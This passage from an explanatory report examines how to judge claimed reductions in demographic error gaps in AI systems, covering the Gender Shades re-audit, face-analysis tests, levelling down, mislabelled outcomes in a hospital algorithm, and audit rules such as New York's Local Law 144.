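After the first test singles out a group, an auditor can check whether the gap has shrunk by recruiting new people from that group and the comparison group, then running both versions on them. Testing only the new version on new people is not enough, because the auditor would still be comparing it with a first result that was made worse by chance. Running both versions on the original people doesn't fully solve the problem either. The auditor chose the group because the old version happened to fail often on those particular people, so a new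 version that was no better overall would probably fail on fewer of them.

### Improving on a test that the developer knows

A developer who knows what is in a test can improve a system's score on it without improving the system as much elsewhere. The crudest way is to train on the test photographs. A developer can also do this unintentionally, by building several versions and releasing the one with the best score. Suppose ten versions all have a true error rate of 10% among darker-skinned women, and the developer tests each on the same 271 women. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best version's error rate would average about 7.2% on the test but 10% on new faces. In practice the versions would share many errors, which would make the effect smaller.

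A developer may collect training data that resembles the test data, which improves the system for people like those in the test but perhaps not for others in the same broad category. Testing more people from the same population would not reveal this, because the confidence interval applies only to the population that the test represents.

### Gender Shades and its re-audit

The best-known claim of a reduced gap concerns software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++, that classified faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru tested the three programs in April and May 2017 on official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. The photographs showed about 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

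*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The next table compares their error rates with those of lighter-skinned men, the group with the lowest error rates in the second test. The interval for each gap comes from applying Newcombe's method to approximate counts. Applying the method again to the gaps from the two tests gives the interval for the reduction.

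| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 and 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 and 2018 | Remaining gap (95% interval) | Reduction in gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8%, 1.5% | 0%, 0% | 1.5 points (0.1 to 3.7) | 19.3 points (14 to 25) |
| Face++ | 34.5%, 4.1% | 0.8%, 0.5% | 3.6 points (1.3 to 6.6) | 30.1 points (24 to 36) |
| IBM | 34.7%, 17.0% | 0.3%, 0.3% | 16.7 points (12.5 to 21.6) | 17.7 points (10 to 25) |

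All three gaps shrank by far more than chance could explain. Regression to the mean is not a plausible explanation either. IBM's 34.7% error rate had a standard error of about 3 points, and if four groups had the same true error rate, luck would raise the highest measured rate by only about one standard error on average. The gaps narrowed because the programs made fewer errors on darker-skinned women, not because they made more on lighter-skinned men.

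These intervals treat the two audits as if they had tested different people. A paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals, but it would need each person's results from both years. The error totals still set limits on what it could show, and the conclusion is the same at either limit. IBM's program made about 94 errors on darker-skinned women in 2017 and 46 in 2018. The interval for the reduction would be about 13 to 22 points if all 46 women had also been among the 94, and about 9 to 26 points if the two versions had failed on entirely different women.

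The comparison with 2018 is sound because both audits measured the share of each group that the program misclassified. Buolamwini and Gebru call their error rate one minus the positive predictive value, which, taken literally, would be the share of the program's "female" labels that were wrong. That rate would have a different denominator from the second audit's, but Buolamwini and Gebru's published figures fit the group sizes only if they divided each group's errors by its size.

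The second audit left out faces that a program failed to detect. Microsoft's published error rate of 1.52% matches four errors among 263 or 264 women, so its program probably failed to detect seven or eight of the 271 women. Counting those as errors would raise the rate to about 4%, which is nearly three times the published figure but still a large improvement on 20.8%.

It is much harder to show that the audit caused the improvement. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and Kairos, whose programs misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. They regard the contrast with the companies in the first audit as evidence that naming companies publicly works. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so their error rates could have been falling just as fast from a higher starting point.

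IBM also began its work before it saw the results. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said in the MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the paper. Buolamwini had sent IBM the results less than two months earlier. Later papers often omit this uncertainty. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), for example, cites the second audit as showing that public evaluations "can prompt meaningful changes". That is plausible, especially for Microsoft and Face++, but the audit data are much stronger evidence of the improvement than of its cause.

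### What the companies announced

IBM announced in 2018 that its error rate had fallen nearly tenfold. This is consistent with IBM's own version of the parliamentary test, in which the new program misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women, a tenth of the original 34.7%. Independent auditors measured 16.97%, about half the original rate. The results differ mainly because IBM counted only predictions made with at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every prediction. IBM had changed both the program and the scoring rule, but in its announcement it attributed the whole improvement to the program.

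In June 2018 Microsoft announced that it had cut error rates for people with darker skin "by up to 20 times" and for all women by nine times. The announcement did not give the error rates, the number of people tested or the size of the remaining gap. The second audit found a 14-fold reduction for darker-skinned women, so the claim is believable. But that ratio is based on only four remaining errors, which makes it very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 38, and two more errors would have reduced the ratio from 14 to 9.

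Face++, which had the largest reduction, had not replied to Buolamwini and Gebru by February 2018.

Amazon objected to the second audit in January 2019. According to Biometric Update, the company said that the auditors had tested an outdated version and that its own test of a newer one, on 12,000 images across six ethnicities, "found no significant difference in accuracy with respect to gender classification". If Amazon divided the images equally and error rates were around 2%, the test could have detected a gap of just over one percentage point between two ethnicities, which is better evidence than most claims of this kind have. But the test can't show how much the program improved, because both the version and the images had changed. Comparing ethnicities can also miss a gap between women and men within each one.

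### What later tests of face analysis found

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019, using 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities, with 20 celebrities per group. On the gender task, the gap between the best- and worst-served of the four groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon. Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited on this task, had a gap of 19.1 points.

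The tiny gaps for Microsoft and Amazon support the companies' claims, but less strongly than you might expect from 1,600 photographs. There were only 20 people in each group, and celebrities are an easy test. When Raji and colleagues asked the programs to name the people in the photographs, Microsoft's program was right 98.7% of the time and Amazon's 87.3%. The companies had evidently used pictures of many of these people before.

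The same test found gaps of about 29 points in age estimation for both Microsoft and Amazon, and accuracy was again lowest for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the task that auditors publicly test. The study can't confirm this because it has no earlier age results, but it shows that a small gap on one task is a poor guide to the gap on another.

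A later study, *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024), tested gender classification on less familiar faces. The researchers collected photographs of 6,579 professional cricketers. One set came from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, with 562 women and 2,379 men. The other came from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies, with 369 women and 3,269 men. They also ran the programs on several existing photo collections. The table gives the gap in accuracy between women and men.

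| Test set | Microsoft | Amazon | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities from *Saving Face* | 0.1 points | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Chicago Face Database, US faces | 0.3 points | 3.2 points | 12.0 points |
| Chicago Face Database, Indian faces | 0 points | 3.9 points | 19.2 points |
| FairFace, a racially varied collection | 6.8 points | 5.3 points | 6.6 points |
| Cricketers, Australia to South Africa | 3.0 points | 3.6 points | 9.7 points |
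| Cricketers, South Asia and West Indies | 10.6 points | 16.7 points | 38.5 points |

Microsoft's gap ranges from zero to almost 11 points depending on the photographs, and Face++'s from 1 to almost 39. The largest gaps, in the last row, are too large to be noise, with 95% intervals of about 8 to 14 points for Microsoft and 34 to 44 for Face++.

The result limits what the parliamentary test can show. About 263 of the test's 271 darker-skinned women were members of African parliaments, and it included no South Asian country. Companies could have greatly improved their programs for the darker-skinned women in that test and still misclassified many women in India or Pakistan. The result doesn't show that the 2018 improvements were fake, because the programs may have changed again since then, and cropped photographs of athletes may be harder to classify than official portraits.

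The choice of images can create an apparent change even when the system stays the same. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested InsightFace, an open-source program, on computer-generated faces. Among images meant to show unattractive Black women, it identified 53% as female when they came from one version of an image generator and 10% when they came from a newer one. Some of the drop may reflect how the newer generator draws women, since the "correct" answer is whatever gender the researchers requested. Anyone who compared the two figures without noticing the change of generator would think the classifier had become much worse.

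No one can now repeat the original comparison in full. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* states that IBM no longer makes face analysis software and that Microsoft decided to retire its gender classifier. The league, which Buolamwini founded, has stopped distributing the photographs for privacy reasons. It announced the release of the programs' original answers from 2017, but a paired analysis also needs the answers from 2018.

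### A gap cut from 50 points to 1.5

Jaiswal and colleagues retrained Deepface, an open-source program that had classified all the men in their test correctly but only half of the women. They reported that the gap fell from 50 percentage points to 1.5 in one setting. The test set had 480 photographs, with 40 men and 20 women from each of eight countries.

One of their settings gives exactly this figure. It used 16 training photographs, one man and one woman from each country, with digital noise added to half of the photographs.

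| Accuracy | Men before | Women before | Men after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, New Zealand, England, South Africa | 100% | 70% | 89.0% | 100% |
| India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, West Indies | 100% | 30% | 94.4% | 86.3% |
| Average of the two regions | 100% | 50% | 91.7% | 93.1% |

The 1.5 points are an average of two larger gaps in opposite directions. In the first region the program now does 11 points worse on men, and in the second it still does 8 points worse on women. The gap in the second region fell from 70 points to 8, far more than chance could explain with 80 women and 160 men. But the 95% interval for the remaining gap runs from about 1 to 18 points, so the data don't show that it is small. In both regions, part of the narrowing came from new errors on men.

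The training and test photographs came from the same cricket website, so the retrained program's performance on other photographs is more useful evidence. Jaiswal and colleagues tested a version trained on 32 photographs against five other collections. The gap between women and men fell from 30 points to 0.7 on the celebrity photographs, from 39 to 11 on the US faces, from 71 to 8 on the Indian faces and from 56 to 12 on FairFace. It hardly changed on a collection of multiracial faces, going from 15 points to 13. The retraining therefore carried over to new data, but a buyer who expected a gap of 1.5 points would have found one of 8 to 13 on four of the five collections.

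## What a smaller average gap leaves in place

Even if the average gap between groups has shrunk, and the developer has tested enough people to rule out chance, the new version may still serve some people as badly as the old one, or worse.

### Averages and the worst-served group

In an invented example, a system makes errors on 5% of people in a reference group and 13% of people in each of four other groups. The developer then releases an update.

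| Group | Old error rate | New error rate | Old gap | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 5% | 5% | | |
| A | 13% | 7% | 8 points | 2 points |
| B | 13% | 7% | 8 points | 2 points |
| C | 13% | 7% | 8 points | 2 points |
| D | 13% | 19% | 8 points | 14 points |
| Average of A to D | 13% | 10% | 8 points | 5 points |

The average gap has fallen by more than a third, but people in group D now get the wrong result 19% of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, the update prevents 180 errors in groups A, B and C and adds 60 in group D. Weighting the average by group size makes group D even easier to overlook. If group D makes up only 4% of the people in the four groups, the weighted average gap falls from 8 points to about 2.5.

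The largest gap rose from 8 points to 14, so reporting it would reveal the problem. But chance tends to inflate the largest of several gaps, and the largest gap can shrink while others grow. If a later update changed all four gaps to 13 points, the largest gap would fall by one point even though groups A, B and C did far worse.

A gap can also widen when every group's error rate falls. If the reference group's error rate fell from 5% to 1% and another group's fell from 13% to 12%, the gap would grow from 8 percentage points to 11.

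### Difference or ratio

Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 10% to 4% in one group and from 5% to 1% in another of the same size.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, worse-served group | 10% | 4% |
| Error rate, better-served group | 5% | 1% |
| Difference | 5 points | 3 points |
| Ratio of error rates | 2 | 4 |
| Ratio of success rates | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Worse-served group's share of all errors | 67% | 80% |

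The developer could report that the gap had fallen by 40%, and a critic could report that the ratio had doubled. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, explain that the two measures can move in opposite directions when a disease becomes rarer, or more common, in both populations. According to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, when rates fall, this happens if the better-off group has the larger relative fall but not the larger absolute one. Here the better-served group's error rate fell by 80%, against 60% for the other group, but by only 4 percentage points, against 6.

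The argument for reporting the difference is that it can be expressed as a number of people. Per 1,000 people in each group, the worse-served group used to have 50 more errors than the other group and now has 30 more. The difference is also the same size whether a report counts errors or successes, while the ratio depends on which is counted. In the table, the ratio of error rates moves away from 1 while the ratio of success rates moves towards it. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* makes this point about counting people with or without a disease, and advises decision-makers to define the outcome the same way throughout a comparison.

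The case for the ratio is strongest when errors are very rare, as with false alerts from police cameras. The ratio also stays the same if everyone's risk doubles, while the difference doubles. But adding the same amount to everyone's risk lowers the ratio without changing the difference. If error rates rose from 10% and 5% to 15% and 10%, the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5, so a developer whose only target was the ratio could meet it by adding errors for both groups.

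*Race and Mortality Revisited* (2014) criticizes both measures because both tend to change when an outcome becomes more or less common overall. In its example, two groups take a test whose pass mark is then lowered. The gap in pass rates shrinks from 17 points to 8, although nobody's score has changed. This would happen if the two groups' scores followed bell curves half a standard deviation apart and pass rates rose from 80% and 63% to 95% and 87%. The ratio of failure rates would meanwhile rise from about 1.9 to 2.6.

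The same reasoning gives a rough check on the update above. If it had worked like a lower pass mark and cut the better-served group's error rate from 5% to 1%, the other group's rate would have fallen from 10% to about 2.5%. It fell only to 4%, so the better-served group seems to have gained more than a general improvement would explain. The calculation depends on the bell curves, which an auditor may be unable to verify.

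*When the technical is also normative*, which examines a family of health-inequality indices, warns that analysts may present whichever measure best supports their conclusion. Reviews of the subject usually recommend reporting both the difference and the ratio, but many health studies report only the ratio. In this example, the ratio of 4 is a good reason to keep working on the system, but not to go back to the old version, which made three times as many errors.

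### Levelling down

*Monitoring Progress in Equality for the Sustainable Development Goals*, a study of access to family planning, notes that a disparity can shrink through different trends in the two groups. One possibility is levelling down, where the gap narrows because results get worse for the better-served group. Suppose an update raises that group's error rate from 5% to 12% and lowers the other group's from 15% to 14%. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 2, but with 1,000 people in each group, the update adds 70 errors in the better-served group and prevents 10 in the other.

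Narrowing a gap this way takes no skill. If a system gives yes-or-no answers, reversing about 8% of them at random for the better-served group would raise that group's error rate from 5% to 12%. Few developers would do that on purpose, but one who trains a model to minimize the gap can get a similar result by accident, because making a model worse for one group is usually easier than making it better for another.

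Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that research on fair machine learning defaults to strict equality without doing the analysis that would justify levelling down. They proposed "levelling up", which requires a system to meet a minimum standard for every group. If that standard were an error rate of at most 10%, the old version above would fail for one group and the new version would fail for both, while a version with error rates of 5% and 9% would pass. A rule that allowed gaps of up to 3 points would reject the version with 5% and 9% and approve the new version, which has error rates of 12% and 14%.

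Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, agree that demanding equality can lead to levelling down. They cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive when only 40 units exist. Everyone would die if the medicine were shared equally, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

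But a minimum standard can leave a large inequality in place, and so can the ceiling on false alerts from police cameras. Hertweck and colleagues argue that anyone who sees such an inequality as a sign of injustice also needs a test of equality, though they accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether it signals injustice. The minimum, like an equivalence margin, has to be set before testing.

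Another reply is that hardly anyone thinks only equality matters. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, accepts that most egalitarians also value how well off people are, but argues that, on one way of measuring inequality, the objection still limits how much weight they can give to equality.

An example shows how such a limit could arise. Suppose someone considers one point of gap as bad as *w* points on the average error rate of two equal-sized groups. If one group's error rate rises from 5% to 15% while the other's stays at 15%, the gap falls by 10 points and the average rises by 5. To reject that change, which helps neither group, they must set *w* below 0.5. If *w* is between 0.375 and 0.5, they would still accept a change from 5% and 15% to 12% and 14%, which reduces the gap by 8 points and raises the average by 3.

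People can also object to how an inequality arose rather than to inequality itself. If a system fails darker-skinned people because the developer collected few photographs of them, the complaint is about neglect, and making the system worse for lighter-skinned people would not address it. This seems the best reason to care about gaps, because it explains why unequal error rates can be unfair without implying that every way of equalizing them is an improvement.

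Some losses for the better-served group benefit people in greater need, so they are not levelling down in the objectionable sense. For example, a better algorithm might take ten of a clinic's 100 places from that group and give them to sicker patients from another.

### Badly served people within a group

A group's average error rate can fall while the rate for some of its members rises. Suppose a system's error rate for women falls from 10% to 6% and its error rate for men stays at 4%, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 2. The system could still make more errors for one subgroup of women than it did before, if its error rate for the other women fell enough to bring the average down to 6%.

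| Women | Number | Old errors | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 900 | 72 (8%) | 27 (3%) |
| 75 and over | 100 | 28 (28%) | 33 (33%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 60 (6%) |

A report that compared only women and men would present this as a success. Tests of police face recognition found a similar hidden difference. One program returned false matches far more often for Black women than for Black men.

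Using narrower groups does not fully solve the problem, because a rate can also hide differences between individuals. Suppose a face-recognition lock fails 8% of the time for everyone in a group. After an update, it never fails for 95 of every 100 people and always fails for the other five. The group's failure rate has dropped from 8% to 5%, but those five people can no longer unlock their phones by face.

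Hertweck and colleagues propose counting the people who get a good enough result instead of averaging results across the group. If "good enough" means that the lock works at least 90% of the time, the share falls from 100% to 95%, which reflects the harm. To show how badly an average can mislead, they imagine a group in which 95% of people have slightly too little to survive and 5% have far more than enough. The group's average can be above the survival level even though almost everyone in it is below that level.

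The same problem arises when language models stand in for people in surveys. A model can match a group's average opinion while making its members look much more alike than they are. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend comparing the spread of answers within each group.

### Unequal exposure

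The harm to a group depends on how often its members encounter a system as well as on the error rate. Suppose police use live facial recognition in two neighborhoods and switch to software with equal false alert rates in both. If they then send the cameras to the second neighborhood twice as often as to the first, its residents will still tend to face more false alerts.

| | First neighborhood | Second neighborhood |
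|---|---|---|
| Old false alert rate per scan | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Old scans per resident per year | 1 | 4 |
| Old false alerts per 1,000 residents | 1 | 8 |
| New false alert rate per scan | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| New scans per resident per year | 1 | 8 |
| New false alerts per 1,000 residents | 1 | 8 |

The gap in error rates has closed, but people in the second neighborhood face as many false alerts as before. At these scanning rates, residents of both neighborhoods would face the same risk only if the software's false alert rate in the second were an eighth of its rate in the first, and it would be much easier to send the cameras to the second neighborhood less often.

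Differences in disease prevalence have a similar effect. If an app misses 20% of cancers in each of two groups, but 1% of people in the first group and 3% in the second have cancer, it misses cancer in two of every 1,000 people in the first group and six of every 1,000 in the second.

Heavy scrutiny can also distort the data that developers use to build and test a system. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, note that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups. If officers search one neighborhood more often than another, they will record more offenses there even if people in both offend equally often.

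### When equal error rates are weak evidence of fairness

Testers count errors by comparing a system's answers with labels, the answers recorded as correct. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, a test can show equal error rates when the true rates are far apart.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have cancer, and doctors have diagnosed all of them in the first group but only 50 in the second. An app finds 80 of the 100 diagnosed cancers in the first group and 40 of the 50 in the second, so its false negative rate measured against those diagnoses is 20% in both. But an app trained on doctors' diagnoses may well miss the cancers that doctors miss. If it finds only 10 of the 50 undiagnosed cancers, its true false negative rate in the second group is 50%. Measuring against the diagnoses would also count those 10 correct detections as false alarms.

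Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness, even with correct labels and a representative sample. They consider the best possible model, which correctly predicts each person's true risk given the available information. This model still makes errors, because two people with the same information can have different outcomes. If one group has more people whose outcomes are hard to predict, the best model will make more errors on that group.

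This invented example illustrates covariate shift. A medical score divides people into three risk levels, and people at the same level have the same risk in both groups. The model flags anyone who is more likely than not to have the disease.

| Score | Risk of disease | Model's answer | Error rate | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | Clear | 5% | 80 | 40 |
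| Medium | 40% | Clear | 40% | 10 | 40 |
| High | 80% | Flag | 20% | 10 | 20 |

The model makes errors on 10% of people in group A and 22% in group B, because B has four times as many people with medium scores. No model could make fewer errors in either group using this score alone, so the 12-point gap is not evidence that the developer did a bad job. Equal error rates would be more suspicious, because a model with a 22% error rate in both groups would make 12 avoidable errors for every 100 people in group A without benefiting anyone in group B.

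Pfohl and colleagues suggest a second comparison alongside the usual one. To examine group B, the auditor weights all the people tested so that their mix of scores matches B's, then compares the weighted error rate with B's own. Both are 22% here, so the mix of scores accounts for the whole gap. If B's own error rate were higher, the auditor would have to look for another cause, such as a score that means different things in the two groups.

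The right factor to adjust for depends on why the groups differ. If a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, a model that ignores group membership will have the same false positive rate in both groups and the same false negative rate in both. Its overall accuracy can still differ between the groups, and the auditor would then adjust for who has the disease instead of for the score.

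Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data. When a model predicted who earned more than $50,000, people's recorded characteristics explained a good part of the differences in performance by race and ethnicity. When it predicted who had public health insurance, those characteristics generally did not explain the differences, and adding each person's race or ethnicity as an input improved the predictions for nearly every group.

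A useless model can pass this kind of check. A model that cleared everyone in the invented example would have error rates of 16% in group A and 34% in group B, and the mix of scores would again explain the whole gap. Explaining a gap also doesn't justify it. Group B might have more people at medium risk because of polluted air or poor medical care, and those causes would be unjust even if no model could do better.

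Selection bias is harder to deal with. Pfohl and colleagues show that if people's chance of appearing in the data depends on both their health and their group, even the best model for those data can give misleading predictions for everyone else. The ordinary and adjusted comparisons can then both fail, and the auditor needs an explicit assumption about how people came to be in the sample.

### Relabeling a hospital algorithm

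The best-known example of a skewed label comes from the commercial program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. US health systems use it to find patients who need extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

The researchers examined records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The program looked fair when they compared its scores with costs, but not when they compared its scores with health.

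| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the score for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The researchers link this to barriers such as poverty and distrust of the health system, which lead to less care for the same illness. Accurate predictions of cost therefore understated Black patients' need for care. An auditor who measured only errors in predicted cost would have found almost nothing wrong, and improving those predictions would not have corrected the bias.

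The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the label from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

That figure counts chronic conditions, not patients who received extra care or whose health improved. It also doesn't account for how serious the conditions were. At the hospital, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes than white patients with the same score, and the 84% doesn't measure how much the new label reduced those differences. If doctors were less likely to diagnose Black patients, the count would miss some of the remaining need.

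The figure also does not show who benefited. The hospital study compared Black patients as a whole with white patients, and the researchers acknowledge that their categories did not let them study intersectional racial and ethnic identities. The 84% reduction was measured in national data that covered only people with commercial insurance, so it could be larger or smaller among older patients on Medicare, who made up more than a quarter of the hospital sample.

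The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients with the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. A separate simulation started with the original program's choices and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The difference between 26.7% and 46.5% suggests that choosing a better outcome to predict would not by itself produce the same selection as perfect knowledge of patients' illnesses. It does not measure the remaining bias, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly.

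Doctors also influenced who received help by deciding whether to enroll many of the patients the program referred to them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each range of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

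The new label made the program less likely to treat low spending as a sign of good health, but Black patients still received less care for the same illnesses. According to the summary printed with the paper in *Science*, changing the label "eliminates the racial bias" in predicting who needs extra care. The paper's own figures do not support that, because 7,758 excess conditions remained.

### Whether to accept a partial improvement

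A reduction of 84% is still a large benefit, and the researchers achieved it by changing what the program predicted, without any special fairness technique. Delaying the new label until it removed the last 16% would have meant keeping a program with more than six times the measured bias. Obermeyer and colleagues treated the change as a first step and planned further work with the manufacturer, which seems the right approach.

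A requirement to eliminate a gap can also be impossible to meet. Hertweck and colleagues note that no real system perfectly achieves an ideal of justice, and the example with three levels of risk shows that even the best model can have unequal error rates. A developer who must show a gap of zero may have to level down, or leave a bad system in use while looking for a perfect one.

The usual worry about accepting a partial improvement is that once a company announces it has fixed a problem, customers may stop asking about it and the company may move its engineers to other work. That is a good reason to object to the announcement and insist on another test, but it is seldom a reason to withhold the improvement from people who would benefit now.

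Group D in the first example is an exception, because its error rate rises from 130 to 190 per 1,000 people while everyone else's falls. The update prevents 120 errors overall, but if the errors are missed cancers, a hospital would have good reason to keep the old version until the developer finds out what went wrong for group D.

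## What a report should contain and how it should word its claims

A hospital can judge an update like that one only if the developer's report gives group D its own row, with enough detail to tell a real rise in errors from noise. Several rules and standards cover such reports, but all leave out something readers need.

### What existing standards require

ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024) gives the most thorough guidance on planning. It is an international standard for testing systems that recognize people by their faces or other physical traits. To conform to it, testers must write a plan before testing that names the groups, the error measures, the size of gap that matters, the target number of people, and the target rates of false alarms and missed differences. The plan should also state the statistical tests and the expected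 uncertainty.

The standard sets no acceptable gap and leaves that decision to regulators and buyers. It also excludes programs that estimate gender or age, so it would not apply to the classifiers in *Gender Shades*. It defines a confidence interval correctly, but a note beneath the definition equates 95% with the probability that the true value lies within the limits, which is close to the usual misreading. ISO/IEC listed the standard for revision in January 2025, less than four months after publishing it.

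*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is one of two sets of voluntary recommendations for medical researchers. It gives a 27-item checklist for studies of models that predict illness. Under the checklist, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups", justify the size of the study, and give the number of participants and of outcome events, such as diagnoses, in each analysis. Researchers decide which subgroups are "key", and the checklist wasn't written with large language models in mind.

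*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, which are more specific about groups. Developers should identify the groups at risk before testing, report each one's results with its uncertainty, and explain when they have no data on a group. They should then look for problems in other groups, and disclose whether the system uses different thresholds for different people. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices also recommends reporting performance by subgroup.

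New York City's Local Law 144 makes reporting a legal duty for employers who use software to screen job applicants. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the required "bias audit" must contain.

| | Counts | Intervals | Correction for many tests | Margin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Target sample size in the plan | Expected uncertainty in the plan | None named in the planning rules | Gap of interest in the plan, but no limit | Voluntary, revision begun in 2025 |
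| Collins and colleagues | Participants and outcome events | Yes | No | No | Voluntary unless a journal or funder requires it |
| Alderman and colleagues | Under-represented groups | Yes | No | No | Voluntary unless a regulator or funder requires it |
| DCWP | Yes | No | No | No | Law, in effect since 2023 |

No general standard could set one margin for every system, but a hospital or police force can write its own margin into the contract when it buys a system.

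### New York's hiring audits

An audit under Local Law 144 compares how often the software selects people from each group. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Employers must publish the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two. None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody checks whether the software rejected people who could have done the job.

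DCWP's worked example shows why the missing intervals matter. Many employers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, following the "four-fifths rule" in the federal guidelines that DCWP cites. Only one of the example's 14 combined groups has a ratio below 0.8.

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.00 | |
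| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| Native American women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.79 | 0.44 to 1.40 |

The published figures would draw attention to Native American women, but one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The evidence of a disparity is much stronger for Black men, whose ratio is above 0.8. Their gap with White men has a p-value of about 0.014, but it would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 13 comparisons in the table.

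The counts are useful even without intervals because readers can use them to check the arithmetic. The example's table by ethnicity lists 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants as selected, for a ratio of 0.97. In the table of combined groups, Hispanic men and women add up to 172 selected out of 395, which would make the ratio 0.84. Applicants of unknown sex can't explain the mismatch, because the first table has only 13 more applicants but 32 more selections.

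An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. A percentage is the wrong kind of limit because precision depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the data. DCWP's second example has 168 applicants, including two groups of four people. Each of these groups makes up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor can't leave it out, even though one person's score changes the group's rate by 25 points. But in an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900.

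The rule also lets employers use made-up or specially collected test data if they have too little of their own for a "statistically significant bias audit", a phrase it doesn't define. Statistical significance applies to differences between groups rather than to audits, and taken literally the phrase would rule out any audit that found no disparity. DCWP presumably meant an audit with enough people in it.

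Combining data from several employers, which the rule allows, makes small groups larger but can hide disparities. Suppose one employer's software selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another's selects 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. The combined impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates equal selection rates, but each employer's own ratio is 0.67. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study of a similar problem, in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

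According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement of the law was "ineffective", with poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, predicts more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

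### A model report

A good report can be short. Suppose a bank uses software to compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document when someone opens an account by phone. An earlier test suggested that version 3.1 of the software often rejected Black women, so the testers recruited new people and ran both version 3.1 and its replacement, version 4.2, on all of them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
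| System | Version 4.2, match threshold 0.71 |
| Error | Rejecting the rightful owner of the document, including when the software finds no face |
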